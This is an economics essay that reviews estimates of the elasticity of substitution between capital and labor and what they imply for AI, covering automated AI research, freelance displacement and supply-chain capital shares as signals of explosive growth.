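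The estimate of 0.97 is imprecise, however. The slope of this regression is σ − 1, so the estimate is one if prices and shares are unrelated in the data. Bad data also produce an estimate near one, whereas in the regression for capital described above they produce an estimate near zero. Glover and Short acknowledge this and argue that better data would push most of their estimates further below one. That is right only if the true value is below one, which their results cannot establish. For developed countries alone, the average is 1.03, and the 90 percent confidence intervals reach as high as 1.24.

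### What thousands of estimates add up to

Gechert and colleagues analyzed estimates from 121 studies published before August 2018, recording 71 characteristics of the data, method and publication behind each estimate. The average is 0.9 when every study is weighted equally. About three quarters of the estimates lie between 0 and 1, and 21 percent are above 1. The distribution has two peaks, one near 0 and one just under 1, as we would expect if some methods are biased toward 0 and others toward 1.

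They then looked for publication bias, the distortion that arises when researchers are more likely to report some results than others. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so an economist who gets −0.4 from noisy data will suspect a mistake and try another specification. One who gets 1.4 from equally noisy data has no such reason to doubt the result. Even if both act sensibly, the published average ends up too high.

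If this is happening, imprecise estimates should be higher than precise ones, because large errors survive in only one direction. Without selection there should be no such pattern. The test is a regression of each estimate on its standard error:

estimate = 0.49 + 0.88 × standard error.

An estimate with a standard error of 0.5 is thus typically 0.44 higher than a perfectly precise one. The intercept, about 0.5, is the average after correction. Four more elaborate methods give corrected averages between 0.43 and 0.55. There are other signs of selective publication. By one calculation, positive estimates are six times as likely to be published as negative ones. Thirty estimates fall just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only nine fall just below it.

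Some methods might produce both larger estimates and larger errors, which would look like publication bias even if there were none. To check, Gechert and colleagues used only the part of the standard error that reflects sample size. The corrected average fell to 0.28, so this explanation does not justify the higher figure.

To get their headline number of 0.3, they also favor industry data over country data and favor methods that use the first-order condition for capital. A fuller list of preferred practices also gives 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.60. Switching to country data raises the estimate to 0.50 and the top of the interval to 0.81.

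The corrected average of 0.5 seems more reliable than 0.3 because it depends on fewer judgments about which methods are best. The procedure that produces 0.3 for the long run also gives −0.11 for the short run, which is impossible for a true elasticity. This suggests that the adjustments may overcorrect when added together. Gechert and colleagues also concede that a meta-analysis can correct a flaw only if at least one of the original studies avoided it. If nearly all of them made poor assumptions about A and B, averaging more than three thousand estimates would not help.

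*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) analyzes 2,419 estimates from 77 studies for the United States alone. It puts the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87 and, like Gechert and colleagues, rejects a value of one. An earlier version, *The Elasticity of Factor Substitution Between Capital and Labor in the US*, used 738 estimates and found a narrower range of 0.6 to 0.7.

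The two teams disagree about why studies differ. Knoblach and colleagues trace most of the variation to how researchers model technical change, as the impossibility result would lead us to expect. Gechert and colleagues find that these modeling choices have little systematic effect. Both could be right, because the wrong assumption about g can push an estimate up or down depending on the data, as the table above shows. It could therefore scatter the estimates widely without moving their average much.

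Different definitions also explain some of the spread. Short-run elasticities are lower than long-run ones by almost 0.4 on average. Net elasticities, which measure output and capital after subtracting depreciation, are also lower than gross ones. Depreciation matters for capital's share because part of capital's gross income only replaces worn-out machines. More capital per unit of output raises capital's gross share if σ, as usually measured, exceeds one. Chirinko and Mallick calculate that for American corporations in 2013, the same σ would have had to exceed 1.68 for more capital to raise the net share. With a σ of 1.25, more capital would have raised the gross share and lowered the net one.

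### The case for higher values

Many economists still think that the long-run σ is close to one, or at least well above 0.5. An old argument for this, made by Balistreri, McDaniel and Wong (2002), is that the true relationship is probably close to Cobb-Douglas, given the structure of most growth models. They could not reject a σ of one in 20 of the 28 American industries they studied, but this is weak support because noisy data make it hard to reject almost any value. The theoretical argument is not compelling either, because steady labor-augmenting progress keeps income shares constant at any σ.

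A better argument is that substitution takes time. A bakery can't do much to change how many people its current oven needs, but when the oven wears out the owner can buy a different design, and over decades engineers develop new designs in response to wages. León-Ledesma and Satchi's *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share* (2015) works out how such choices among technologies affect the long-run elasticity. If these choices matter a lot, estimates based on yearly changes miss most of the substitution. Chirinko and Mallick's results partly answer this argument. Filtering out short-run movements raised their estimate, but moving the cutoff beyond eight years hardly changed it. However, they had only 46 years of data, so they could not observe a shift in technology that takes two generations.

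Substitution also occurs between firms and industries. When wages rise, customers buy more of the things machines make cheaply, so the economy uses more capital per worker even if no factory changes its methods. Chirinko and Mallick let each industry have its own σ and weighted the results by the industries' capital, which raised the total from 0.41 to 0.66. For a group of six mostly service industries, whose importance has been growing, they got 0.86. These figures are much closer to one, even though the researchers' main estimate is among the lower ones. They do not include customers' switching between industries, which could raise the economy-wide figure further.

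Comparisons between countries point to higher values too. John Duffy and Chris Papageorgiou estimated a σ of about 1.5 from international data in 2000. If σ were well above one and technical change purely labor-augmenting, countries with more capital per unit of output should have higher capital shares. Aiyar and Dalgaard's *Accounting for Productivity* (2008) found no reliable relationship between the two, which suggests a σ near one. They then estimated σ at 0.8 to 0.9 by comparing how much the return on capital varies between countries with how much the ratio of capital to output varies. When they allowed both A and B to differ between countries, they put the minimum at 0.77.

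Their minimum is hard to reconcile with the 0.3 of Gechert and colleagues, but Aiyar and Dalgaard's test has a weakness. The return on capital is capital's share divided by the ratio of capital to output. If the share and the ratio vary independently, as they roughly do in these data, the return varies more than the ratio, and the test gives a σ somewhat below one no matter why shares differ. Differences in how countries record the income of the self-employed would be enough to produce this result. Aiyar and Dalgaard asked whether Cobb-Douglas is an acceptable approximation for explaining why some countries are richer than others, and their answer of yes is persuasive. Their result is less useful for deciding whether σ is above or below one.

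### How wide the range is

A fair range for the long-run σ in the American economy over the past half century is about 0.4 to 0.9. The lower part fits the studies that use the cost of capital and try hardest to account for technical change, while the upper part allows for slow adjustment and shifts between industries. Most of the evidence is below one, and the meta-analyses exclude a value of one. But their confidence intervals do not fully reflect the possibility that researchers have misjudged technical change, and Glover and Short's intervals and Jerbashian's calculation for Europe both extend above one. A value slightly above one is unlikely for the recent past, but possible.

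That leaves a range about half a unit wide, while a rise of only 0.2, from 0.9 to 1.1, would cross the threshold of 1. An analyst might do better by applying a single method every year and watching for changes, since many of the errors would stay roughly constant. Chirinko and Mallick's standard error of 0.03 is small enough to detect a change of 0.2, provided that the direction of technical change did not shift at the same time. However, their filter needs three later years of data for every year it covers, so an estimate for 2026 would have to wait for the 2029 data.

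## Do estimates made on older machines apply to AI?

The capital in existing estimates of σ was mostly buildings, vehicles and factory equipment. A forklift replaces several warehouse workers but still needs a driver, and any estimate based on warehouses reflects that. An AI system might also do the driver's job. σ depends on the technology being used, so its value for forklifts may not hold for AI.

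Economists who model AI often assume a value for the elasticity. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) sets the elasticity between AI and labor at 2. In that model, more AI reduces labor's share of income whenever the elasticity is above 1, but it reduces wages only when the elasticity is above about 3. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, cheaper AI weakens demand for formally employed workers if it is a gross substitute for them, and expands their employment if it is a gross complement. For a time, the main evidence in the debate over automating AI research was Oberfield and Raval's work on manufacturing plants. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* objects that thinking and computing power probably replace each other more easily in AI research than inputs do in other fields. Better evidence has to come from AI itself or from computers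 and software, the older technologies most similar to it.

### Computers and software before AI

In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) studied 9 industries, from manufacturing and retail to finance and the arts, in the United States and 11 European countries. They averaged the data over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019 to avoid short-run adjustment and the financial crisis. They estimated how changes in input prices affected each input's share of costs, including a constant for each input to account for steady technical change that favored it.

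When all capital is grouped together, the estimated elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.54, well within the range that older studies support. Computers, communications equipment and software together have an elasticity of 0.82 with all other inputs, and for software alone the figure is 0.39. Both are below 1, so digital capital was still a gross complement to other inputs before 2020, at least in the industries studied.

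A single σ is not enough once there are several kinds of capital. When computers get cheaper, a firm may change how many vehicles it uses as well as how many workers, and the number of computers per worker depends on all these adjustments. The response also depends on which price moved. Bontadini and colleagues therefore use the Morishima elasticity, named after the economist Michio Morishima. If η_ij is the percentage change in the use of input i when the price of input j rises by one percent, the Morishima elasticity is

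M_ij = η_ij − η_jj.

This elasticity is the percentage rise in the amount of i used per unit of j when the price of j rises by one percent, with output and all other prices held fixed. In their estimates, when the price of computing (here including software and communications equipment) falls by 10 percent, firms use 5.8 percent more of it and 0.2 percent less labor. Computing per worker rises by about 6 percent, which is less than the fall in price, so firms spend less on computing relative to wages. As with σ, they would spend relatively more if the elasticity were above one.

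| Capital compared with labor | Elasticity when the price of capital changes | Elasticity when the wage changes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, communications and software | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Buildings, vehicles and other machinery | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Research, design, organization and other intangibles | 0.75 | 0.55 |

With only two inputs, both columns would show the same number. The elasticities between different kinds of capital are also below one, and the highest is 0.89.

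Bontadini and colleagues then simulated 40 years of price changes. If computing gets 10 percent cheaper every year, its share of costs falls to zero within 30 years and labor's share rises. Labor's share rises even more if computing gets 20 percent cheaper a year and other intangibles 10 percent cheaper. Machines become so cheap that firms spend little on them, much as rich countries spend little of their income on food.

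The direction of this result follows from the elasticities, but the later years of the simulation are not credible. The method assumes that each 1 percent fall in price takes a fixed number of percentage points off computing's share of costs. The published elasticities imply that this share starts at about 4 percent. Once it drops below about 1.6 percent, the same arithmetic implies that firms buy less computing as its price falls, which makes no sense. The small starting share also limits the result, because even if it fell to zero, the other shares combined would rise by only 4 points.

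### How far AI is from the old data

The measured price of computing fell by only 0.6 percent a year from 2011 to 2019, the baseline period used by Bontadini and colleagues. For comparison, they built an AI price index from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. They averaged the posted prices for input and output text, starting at $45 per million tokens for GPT-4. (A token is about three quarters of a word.) This average price fell by 24.5 percent a year, although the margin of error includes no fall at all. They then divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This quality-adjusted price fell by 38.5 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14 to 56 percent.

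The adjusted figure depends on the scale of the capabilities index, which its makers fixed arbitrarily by giving one model a score of 130 and another 150. Dividing by the score treats the better model as 15 percent more useful, but a scale that started elsewhere would give a different percentage. Bontadini and colleagues also left out DeepSeek R1, one of the cheapest models, because they regarded its price as a market-entry tactic. Even so, AI has almost certainly been getting cheaper many times faster than computing did in the data behind their elasticities. Firms' responses to a price that hardly moved are a weak guide to what they would do if it fell by a third every year.

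A more basic limit is that an elasticity estimated from industry data mixes how easily machines replace people within a task with how easily one task's output can replace another's. Machines might already replace people completely in some tasks while the combined elasticity stays low, because the remaining tasks limit total output. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which could push the elasticities above one and reverse the rise in labor's share. Their results are therefore most relevant to AI that people use as a tool, as they used spreadsheets and databases, and much less relevant to AI that can run a whole process.

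### Capital that the accounts put somewhere else

If AI were replacing labor across the economy, the income earned by digital capital should rise in many industries. In American data, software's share of income has risen sharply since 2017. Bontadini and colleagues found that most of the rise in digital capital's share occurred in industries that produce software. Elsewhere the share rose only modestly, helped by software research in manufacturing. But their elasticity estimates exclude the sector where digital capital has gained the most, information and communication, which includes software. They left it out partly because substitution might work differently there.

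The digital share may have risen only modestly outside the software industries partly because of how statisticians count cloud services. If an insurance company buys servers and software to process claims, they record an investment, and part of the company's later income counts as a return on that capital. If the company rents the same capacity from a cloud provider, they record the fee as a purchased service, like electricity. The insurer's capital does not grow, and the income appears in the provider's industry. When Bontadini and colleagues counted cloud payments as payments for capital, the digital share outside the software industries rose appreciably. They could not separate AI from ordinary cloud services, so this adjustment does not show how much of the difference is due to AI.

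Renting also lowers the measured elasticity in the industries that use AI. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to that of labor and a firm responds by using 2.8 times as much computing per worker, a σ of 1.5. If the firm used to own all its computing and now rents 30 percent of it, its recorded computing per worker only doubles, and σ appears to be one. If it now rents 60 percent, σ appears to be about 0.2. When official price indexes also miss part of the fall in price, an estimate based on cost shares moves further from one.

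This bias probably had a small effect on the estimate of 0.54, because computing was a small part of all capital and the data end in 2019. It matters much more for anyone repeating the estimate every year as a warning. Firms mostly buy AI by subscription or by the token, so the true σ could rise while the measured σ fell. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts helps only a little, because it counts software licenses of a year or more and some long leases of dedicated cloud hardware as investment by the user, but not pay-as-you-go access to AI models. For a whole country, the bias is smaller if the cloud providers are in that country, because the missing capital income then appears in their accounts.

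### Computing power and researchers at AI companies

The two conflicting estimates reported earlier for computing power and researchers come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, which uses data on AI companies instead of the older data. Each of its 27 observations covers one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu took the price of computing from rental rates for the chips each company probably used, and headcounts from a commercial database that does not distinguish researchers from other staff. They took pay from financial statements where they existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites.

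Their baseline uses the standard relation between quantities and prices:

log(research computing / staff) = constant + σ log(pay / price of computing).

Computing became much cheaper relative to pay over the decade, and computing per employee rose more than proportionally. The slope, which is the estimate of σ, is 2.58.

The alternative starts from the idea that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, because a trick that helps a small model may not help a big one. In this version, the input to research is the number of such experiments a company can afford, and the equation gains a term for the computing used in training:

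log(research computing / staff) = constant + σ log(pay / price of computing) + (1 − σ) log(training computing).

The largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as one would expect if experiments and researchers are complements. If companies could easily have replaced experiments with researchers, they would have shifted spending toward researchers. The estimate of σ is −0.10, or effectively zero.

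However, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This is a serious problem for the alternative version, because the same series appears on both sides of the equation and the number of full-scale experiments never changes. The equation fits 98 percent of the variation in the data, but much of that fit follows automatically from the repeated series. In effect, the equation estimates how headcount varied with prices at a given level of training.

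The baseline estimate is also fragile. Using only data from 2020 onwards leaves 16 observations and lowers the estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below one is quite possible. In another check, Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing and got 0.89. They describe this result as similar to the others, even though it is below one rather than above. An error in the price of computing could well change the estimate by this much. Better algorithms let researchers do the same experiment with fewer operations, so the effective price of computing falls faster than rental rates do. A larger fall in price with the same change in quantities implies a lower σ.

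Readers of Whitfill and Wu's forum post about the estimates raised other objections. One calculated that their method would put OpenAI's research computing at about $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that such an error does not affect σ if it is unrelated to relative prices. That is true, but it is hard to check whether the error meets this condition. Another reader doubted that the companies, which were growing very fast, were choosing the cheapest mix of inputs. Whitfill agreed that the cost of hiring quickly and bulk discounts on chips could bias the result. The standard errors are also unreliable because the data cover only four companies.

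### What each result means for AI that improves itself

Suppose that AI can do everything human researchers do and that the stock of chips is fixed. With the notation used earlier for research, in which β measures how fast ideas get harder to find and λ is the exponent on research effort, progress in algorithms accelerates without limit under these conditions:

| σ between computing and researchers | Condition for an explosion |
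|---|---|
| above one | λ > β |
| one | (1 − c)λ > β, where c is the weight on computing |
| below one | β < 0 |

The last condition means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible. If it were true, human researchers alone could cause an explosion. The condition for a σ above one is much easier to meet. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With a σ of one and a weight of two thirds on computing, these estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for an explosion. A similar calculation by Anson Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also gives a result below one.

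A reply in the forum discussion weakens this conclusion considerably. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, but they may also reduce the compute needed for experiments. If both improve at the same rate, a fixed stock of chips supports more thinking and more experiments, and neither becomes scarce. The condition for an explosion is then λ > β at any value of σ. Whitfill agreed and said the point had changed his view. The argument doesn't hold if every useful experiment has to be as large as the newest model, because efficiency gains then go into making both bigger. A company could avoid this by keeping its models the same size for a while.

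The dispute is therefore less about σ than about whether researchers can learn from small experiments what works at large scale. Josephson calls this a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they may learn little about the largest models from small experiments. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected computing for experiments to be a bottleneck. But they also thought that abundant AI labor could get much more out of limited computing by designing and choosing experiments better, and that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. Even with an elasticity below one, progress could speed up a lot before the ceiling took effect.

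Whitfill and Wu said that, if forced to choose, they would pick the version with full-scale experiments, because adding training to the baseline should not have changed the estimate if the baseline was right. They admitted that this reasoning is far from conclusive. Given the problem with research computing, neither version deserves much confidence.

Another approach is to measure directly how much AI progress speeds up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on reported gains among AI engineers, it estimates that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising. The calculation is rough, but it compares a trend with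 a threshold without having to determine σ first.

AI companies have better data on σ. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, computing for experiments, and computing for AI that does research. The Information reported leaked figures showing that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. A series of such figures, with prices, would be far more useful than the assumed ratio of one third. Ho and Whitfill also propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, so that their computing varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

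### Direct evidence on AI and workers

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens 2026) comes closest to a direct estimate of substitution outside AI companies. It uses payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company, to follow firms that were paying for freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT came out. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending that went to freelance sites fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. The study also compares firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had not. In the most reliant group, each dollar cut from freelance spending went with 3 cents of extra spending on AI. In the next group, it went with 30 cents, though the effect there was significant only in the last quarter.

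These figures measure a possible cost saving, not σ. We cannot tell from a ratio of 3 cents to a dollar how much more AI the firm would buy if its price fell by one percent. AI spending did rise relative to freelance spending as AI got cheaper, which suggests a σ above one for this kind of work. But AI models were also new, and firms would have spent more on them even at constant prices as they learned what to use them for. AI's share of spending also rose by more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere. The most reliant firms had been spending unusually heavily on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. The records also omit spending on AI from Google and Microsoft, and the pay of any engineers hired to make the new tools work.

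Payroll data suggest that AI is substituting for some workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for shocks to their firms. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work, and employment of experienced workers was stable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks more exposed to AI between 2010 and 2023 later had lower demand for labor. In its model, jobs can survive this because a worker who loses only a few tasks to AI can spend more time on the others.

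Other studies find little loss of employment, or even gains. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that demand for freelance skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, but also Danish evidence of economic effects smaller than 1 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses American census data and finds that 66 percent of firms that use AI use it to assist with tasks, while only 2 percent report cutting jobs because of it. Employment did tend to decline, however, where firms had built AI more deeply into their operations. *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links Ramp's payments to workforce records for 21,559 firms. Over the two years after adopting AI, the firms that spent the most on it had about 10 percent more employees, and 12 percent more entry-level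 staff, than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. The heaviest spenders were already growing faster than other firms, and the comparison may not fully correct for that.

Stevens's two results are compatible, because a firm might replace its freelance translators with AI, cut its prices, win customers and hire more salespeople. σ concerns the inputs needed for the same output, so growth in a firm's headcount can't be used to infer σ without knowing how much its output grew. Falling employment in one occupation isn't a reliable measure either, because the occupation may have shrunk for lack of customers, or its work may have moved to colleagues with AI tools.

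None of these records contains the independent price movements needed to estimate σ. Most firms pay the same posted prices for AI, and wages have not provided the variation either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment to AI came mainly through the number of jobs, while pay changed little.

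## How much do industries differ?

When wages rise, firms replace workers with machines, and customers switch to products that take little labor to make. An economy-wide σ combines both responses, so it can change even if machines have become no better at replacing people. It can also stay almost constant while machines take over a whole industry.

### From single plants to a whole sector

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, give a formula for combining the two responses. In its simplest version, many plants sell competing products and all have the same elasticity between capital and labor:

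σ = (1 − χ) × plant elasticity + χ × demand elasticity.

The demand elasticity is the percentage by which a plant's sales fall when it raises its price by one percent. The weight χ (chi) measures how much plants differ in their reliance on capital:

χ = Σ θᵢ(αᵢ − α)² / [α(1 − α)].

αᵢ is capital's share of what plant i spends on capital and labor, α is that share for all plants combined, and θᵢ is plant i's share of total spending on capital and labor. If every plant has the same capital share, χ is zero, because a wage increase raises all their costs equally and gives customers no reason to switch. If some plants use only capital and the rest use only labor, χ is one.

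Take two plants of equal size, one with a capital share of 20 percent and the other with 40 percent. The average is 30 percent, so χ is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. A one percent rise in wages raises costs by 0.8 percent at the first plant and 0.6 percent at the second, which then wins customers. With a plant elasticity of 0.4 and a demand elasticity of 4,

σ = 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.58.

With these elasticities, σ passes one when χ reaches 0.17. Suppose a few firms automate completely while their competitors keep a capital share of 30 percent. By the formula, σ reaches one once the automated firms account for about 9 percent of the industry's spending on capital and labor, even though their competitors are no better at replacing workers than before. AI could raise σ in this way, and studies of individual firms would not detect it. This happens only where customers readily switch between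 automated and ordinary suppliers.

### What the American plants show

Oberfield and Raval applied the method to the U.S. Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. To estimate the plant elasticity, they compared plants in the same industry in areas with different wages, assuming that capital costs the same everywhere. If the elasticity is 0.4, a plant in an area with 10 percent higher wages should spend about 6 percent less on capital relative to its wage bill. Wage differences between areas last for decades, so the comparison should reflect plants' long-run choices.

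The main danger is that wages may be high in some places because workers there are unusually productive, which would push the estimate toward one. Oberfield and Raval also used wage differences that come from other sources. For example, people accept lower pay to live in a pleasant climate, and a nationwide boom in a service industry raises wages most in the towns where that industry is large. The estimates hardly changed, and most put the plant elasticity between 0.3 and 0.5.

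Plants within an industry were fairly similar, with an average χ of about 0.1. Demand elasticities ranged from 3 to 7 in 1987, but materials make up about half of plants' costs, which weakens the effect of local wages on prices. After adjusting for this, the number used in place of the demand elasticity averages 2.9. (In the example of the automated firms, that would raise the required 9 percent to about 14 percent.) This gives an average σ for 1987 of 0.68 within industries and a σ of 0.72 for manufacturing as a whole.

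Shifts of demand between industries add little to σ. Customers switch less readily between the products of different industries than between similar products within one industry, and Oberfield and Raval set the elasticity of demand between industries at one. At that value, shifts between industries can move σ toward one but not past it.

Across years and methods, Oberfield and Raval estimate that σ for manufacturing is between 0.5 and 0.7. Allowing for plants that open or close in response to wages widens the average range to 0.35–0.65. Because the estimates come from comparing areas, they also leave out any new machines that inventors develop for the whole country when wages rise. Oberfield and Raval show that, in a standard model of such inventions, including these machines would move σ closer to one but not above it.

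*Micro Data and Macro Technology* estimates that σ fell from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. About half of the fall came from a lower demand elasticity, inferred from the gap between plants' revenue and costs. So a change in profit margins moved σ by almost 0.1, about half the distance between 0.9 and 1.1. The trend also depends on the method. An earlier version of the paper (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) found that σ was stable at about 0.7.

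The formula gives a very different answer for India. *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?* (Raval 2019) reports a σ of 1.1 for Indian manufacturing, using the same plant and demand elasticities as for the United States. The difference comes entirely from χ, because Indian plants vary much more in how heavily they rely on machines. Errors in plant records would exaggerate that variation, so the figure may be too high. Even if it is right, it reflects workshops competing with modern factories rather than unusually capable machines, so treating any σ above one as a warning of explosive growth would have produced a false alarm.

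### Agriculture, manufacturing and services

*Sectoral Technology and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Herrington and Valentinyi, 2015) estimates σ for three broad sectors of the American economy from 1947 to 2010. It uses a normalized system of equations like those described earlier, with A and B growing at constant rates. Chirinko and Mallick report comparable figures for 1960 to 2005.

| | Agriculture | Manufacturing | Services |
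|---|---|---|---|
| Herrendorf and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Chirinko and Mallick | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The two studies rank the sectors in opposite orders. Chirinko and Mallick have no ready explanation, but suggest that the omission of land, skills or intangible capital from the equations may partly explain the difference. The high figure for agriculture fits the history of American farming, where tractors and harvesters replaced a lot of labor after the Second World War. But if mechanization came in a burst, the assumption of steady technical progress would be wrong, and some of the burst's effect could be mistaken for a high σ.

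Even within manufacturing, estimates of σ depend heavily on what is assumed about technical change. Raval estimated σ from American manufacturing totals for 1970 to 2010 in three ways. He got 1.9 when he did not allow for biased technical change, 0.56 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 1.07) when he assumed a constant bias, and 0.69 when he let the bias vary over time. The estimates from plant data are more convincing because they do not require an assumption about how technology changed over the years.

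Chirinko and Mallick also estimated σ separately for 35 industries. The estimates range from 0.08 in food processing to 1.16 in finance, insurance and real estate, the only industry with an estimate above one. The estimate is 0.24 for communications, 0.49 for electrical machinery and 0.74 for trade. The standard error for finance is 0.14, so the true value could easily be below one. Without the filter that removes short-run movements, the estimate for finance drops from 1.16 to 0.09. The industry estimates are too imprecise and too dependent on the filter to show which industries have a σ above one.

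### How the mix of industries moves the total

Chirinko and Mallick's economy-wide elasticity of 0.66 is an average weighted by each industry's capital, so it depends on the mix of industries. Suppose an economy has two industries, with elasticities of 0.4 and 1.2. If the second has 40 percent of the capital, the average is 0.72. If its share grows to 80 percent, the average rises to 1.04, even though neither industry's elasticity has changed.

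The weights matter a lot in the real data too. When all 35 industries count equally, the total is only 0.42. Much of the difference comes from finance, insurance and real estate. That industry is also why the figure for six mostly service industries is as high as 0.86, since none of the other five has an elasticity above 0.75. Actual shifts in the industry mix have had a much smaller effect. With each industry's σ held constant, they lowered the total for about 20 years, then raised it by roughly 0.04 from 1980 onwards.

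A large change in a small industry's elasticity could easily go unnoticed in an economy-wide estimate. If an industry with 2 percent of the capital stock went from an elasticity of 0.5 to 3, the economy-wide figure would rise by 0.05, about one standard error of Chirinko and Mallick's estimate. Yet that industry might make robots or chips, where substitution matters most for growth.

Another problem is that Oberfield and Raval's weights depend on α(1 − α), where α is an industry's capital share, as well as on size. An industry therefore counts for less as its capital share approaches 100 percent. At a share of 30 percent this factor is 0.21, and at 95 percent it is less than 0.05, so an industry that has almost finished replacing its workers has little influence on the average of industry elasticities. It still affects the aggregate elasticity, σ, by making industries differ more, but this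 effect can't push σ above one when the elasticity of demand between industries is one.

### Following a dollar down the supply chain

If σ in American agriculture really was 1.58, a whole sector had an elasticity above one for decades without explosive growth. One reason is that factories still needed workers to build the machines that replaced farm workers. A measure that covers the whole supply chain accounts for this labor.

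The network-adjusted capital share is the part of each dollar spent on a product that ends up with owners of capital, counting its maker, the maker's suppliers, their suppliers and so on. For any industry,

network-adjusted share = own capital income per dollar of sales + Σ (spending on each input per dollar of sales × that input's network-adjusted share).

Imagine an economy with only two industries, robots and parts.

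| Use of each dollar of sales | Robot makers | Parts makers |
|---|---|---|
| Income of their own capital | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Wages | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Purchases from the other industry | $0.40 | $0.20 |

If R and P are the network-adjusted capital shares for robots and parts, then R = 0.5 + 0.4P and P = 0.3 + 0.2R, so R = 0.67 and P = 0.43. Of each dollar of revenue, robot makers spend $0.40 on parts and pay $0.50 to capital. Capital therefore gets 83 percent of the $0.60 not spent on parts, which makes robot makers look highly automated. But a third of the money spent on a robot goes to workers, mostly in the parts industry.

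If the robot makers then replace all their own workers and capital receives the ten cents, R rises only to 0.78. It reaches 1 only when parts makers need no workers either. Machines then make robots from machine-made parts, so more machines can produce more robots without more people, as in the models of very fast growth described earlier.

A share R below 100 percent can still speed up growth. Suppose that robots are the only capital in the chain, the workforce is constant and the shares stay fixed as robots multiply. Each percent of technical progress then supports 1/(1 − R) percent growth in the number of robots. This growth is about 3 percent when R is 67 percent, 10 percent when R is 90 percent and 20 percent when R is 95 percent, so an extra point of R adds far more growth when R is already high.

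The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks this share for electronics manufacturing and for whichever sector has the highest share. As of July 1, 2026, the electronics share was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share was flat and below its peak from earlier in the century. The Lab counts both as neutral evidence, even though capital's share of income in the whole economy has kept rising. These data therefore show no sign yet that machines are close to reproducing without labor.

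The measure has two weaknesses. First, the calculation above counts as purchases only what firms use up in production, such as parts. A robot factory's building counts as capital instead, so the income it earns is capital income even though construction workers put it up. A complete loop therefore requires a share of 100 percent for every kind of building and equipment it needs, including power plants. Second, capital income includes profits and the return on land. A chip shortage could raise the share for electronics even if no workers left, and the sector with the highest share could earn most of its income from land or minerals and build no machines.

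On the other hand, following the supply chain avoids the problem with rented computing described earlier. The network-adjusted share for insurance includes the capital income of the insurer's suppliers, including the cloud provider.

### Earlier signals, and more false ones

Industry measures could give warning sooner than national ones because automation is unlikely to reach every industry at once. If machines began to replace workers throughout the production of chips, robots and electricity, the network-adjusted capital shares for those goods would rise while the national share barely moved.

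The mix of production might also change early. *AI industrial takeoff part 1* uses government input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, to calculate how fast an economy's capital could reproduce itself once machines did all the work. Its sequel, *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, estimates that capital could double roughly every year with current technology. It adds that the American economy could not grow that fast immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and raw metal. If that is right, a large shift toward machinery and metals would have to come before the fastest growth. Rearmament or a construction boom could produce a similar shift, though, so the shift would be much better evidence if the network-adjusted shares for machinery were rising too.

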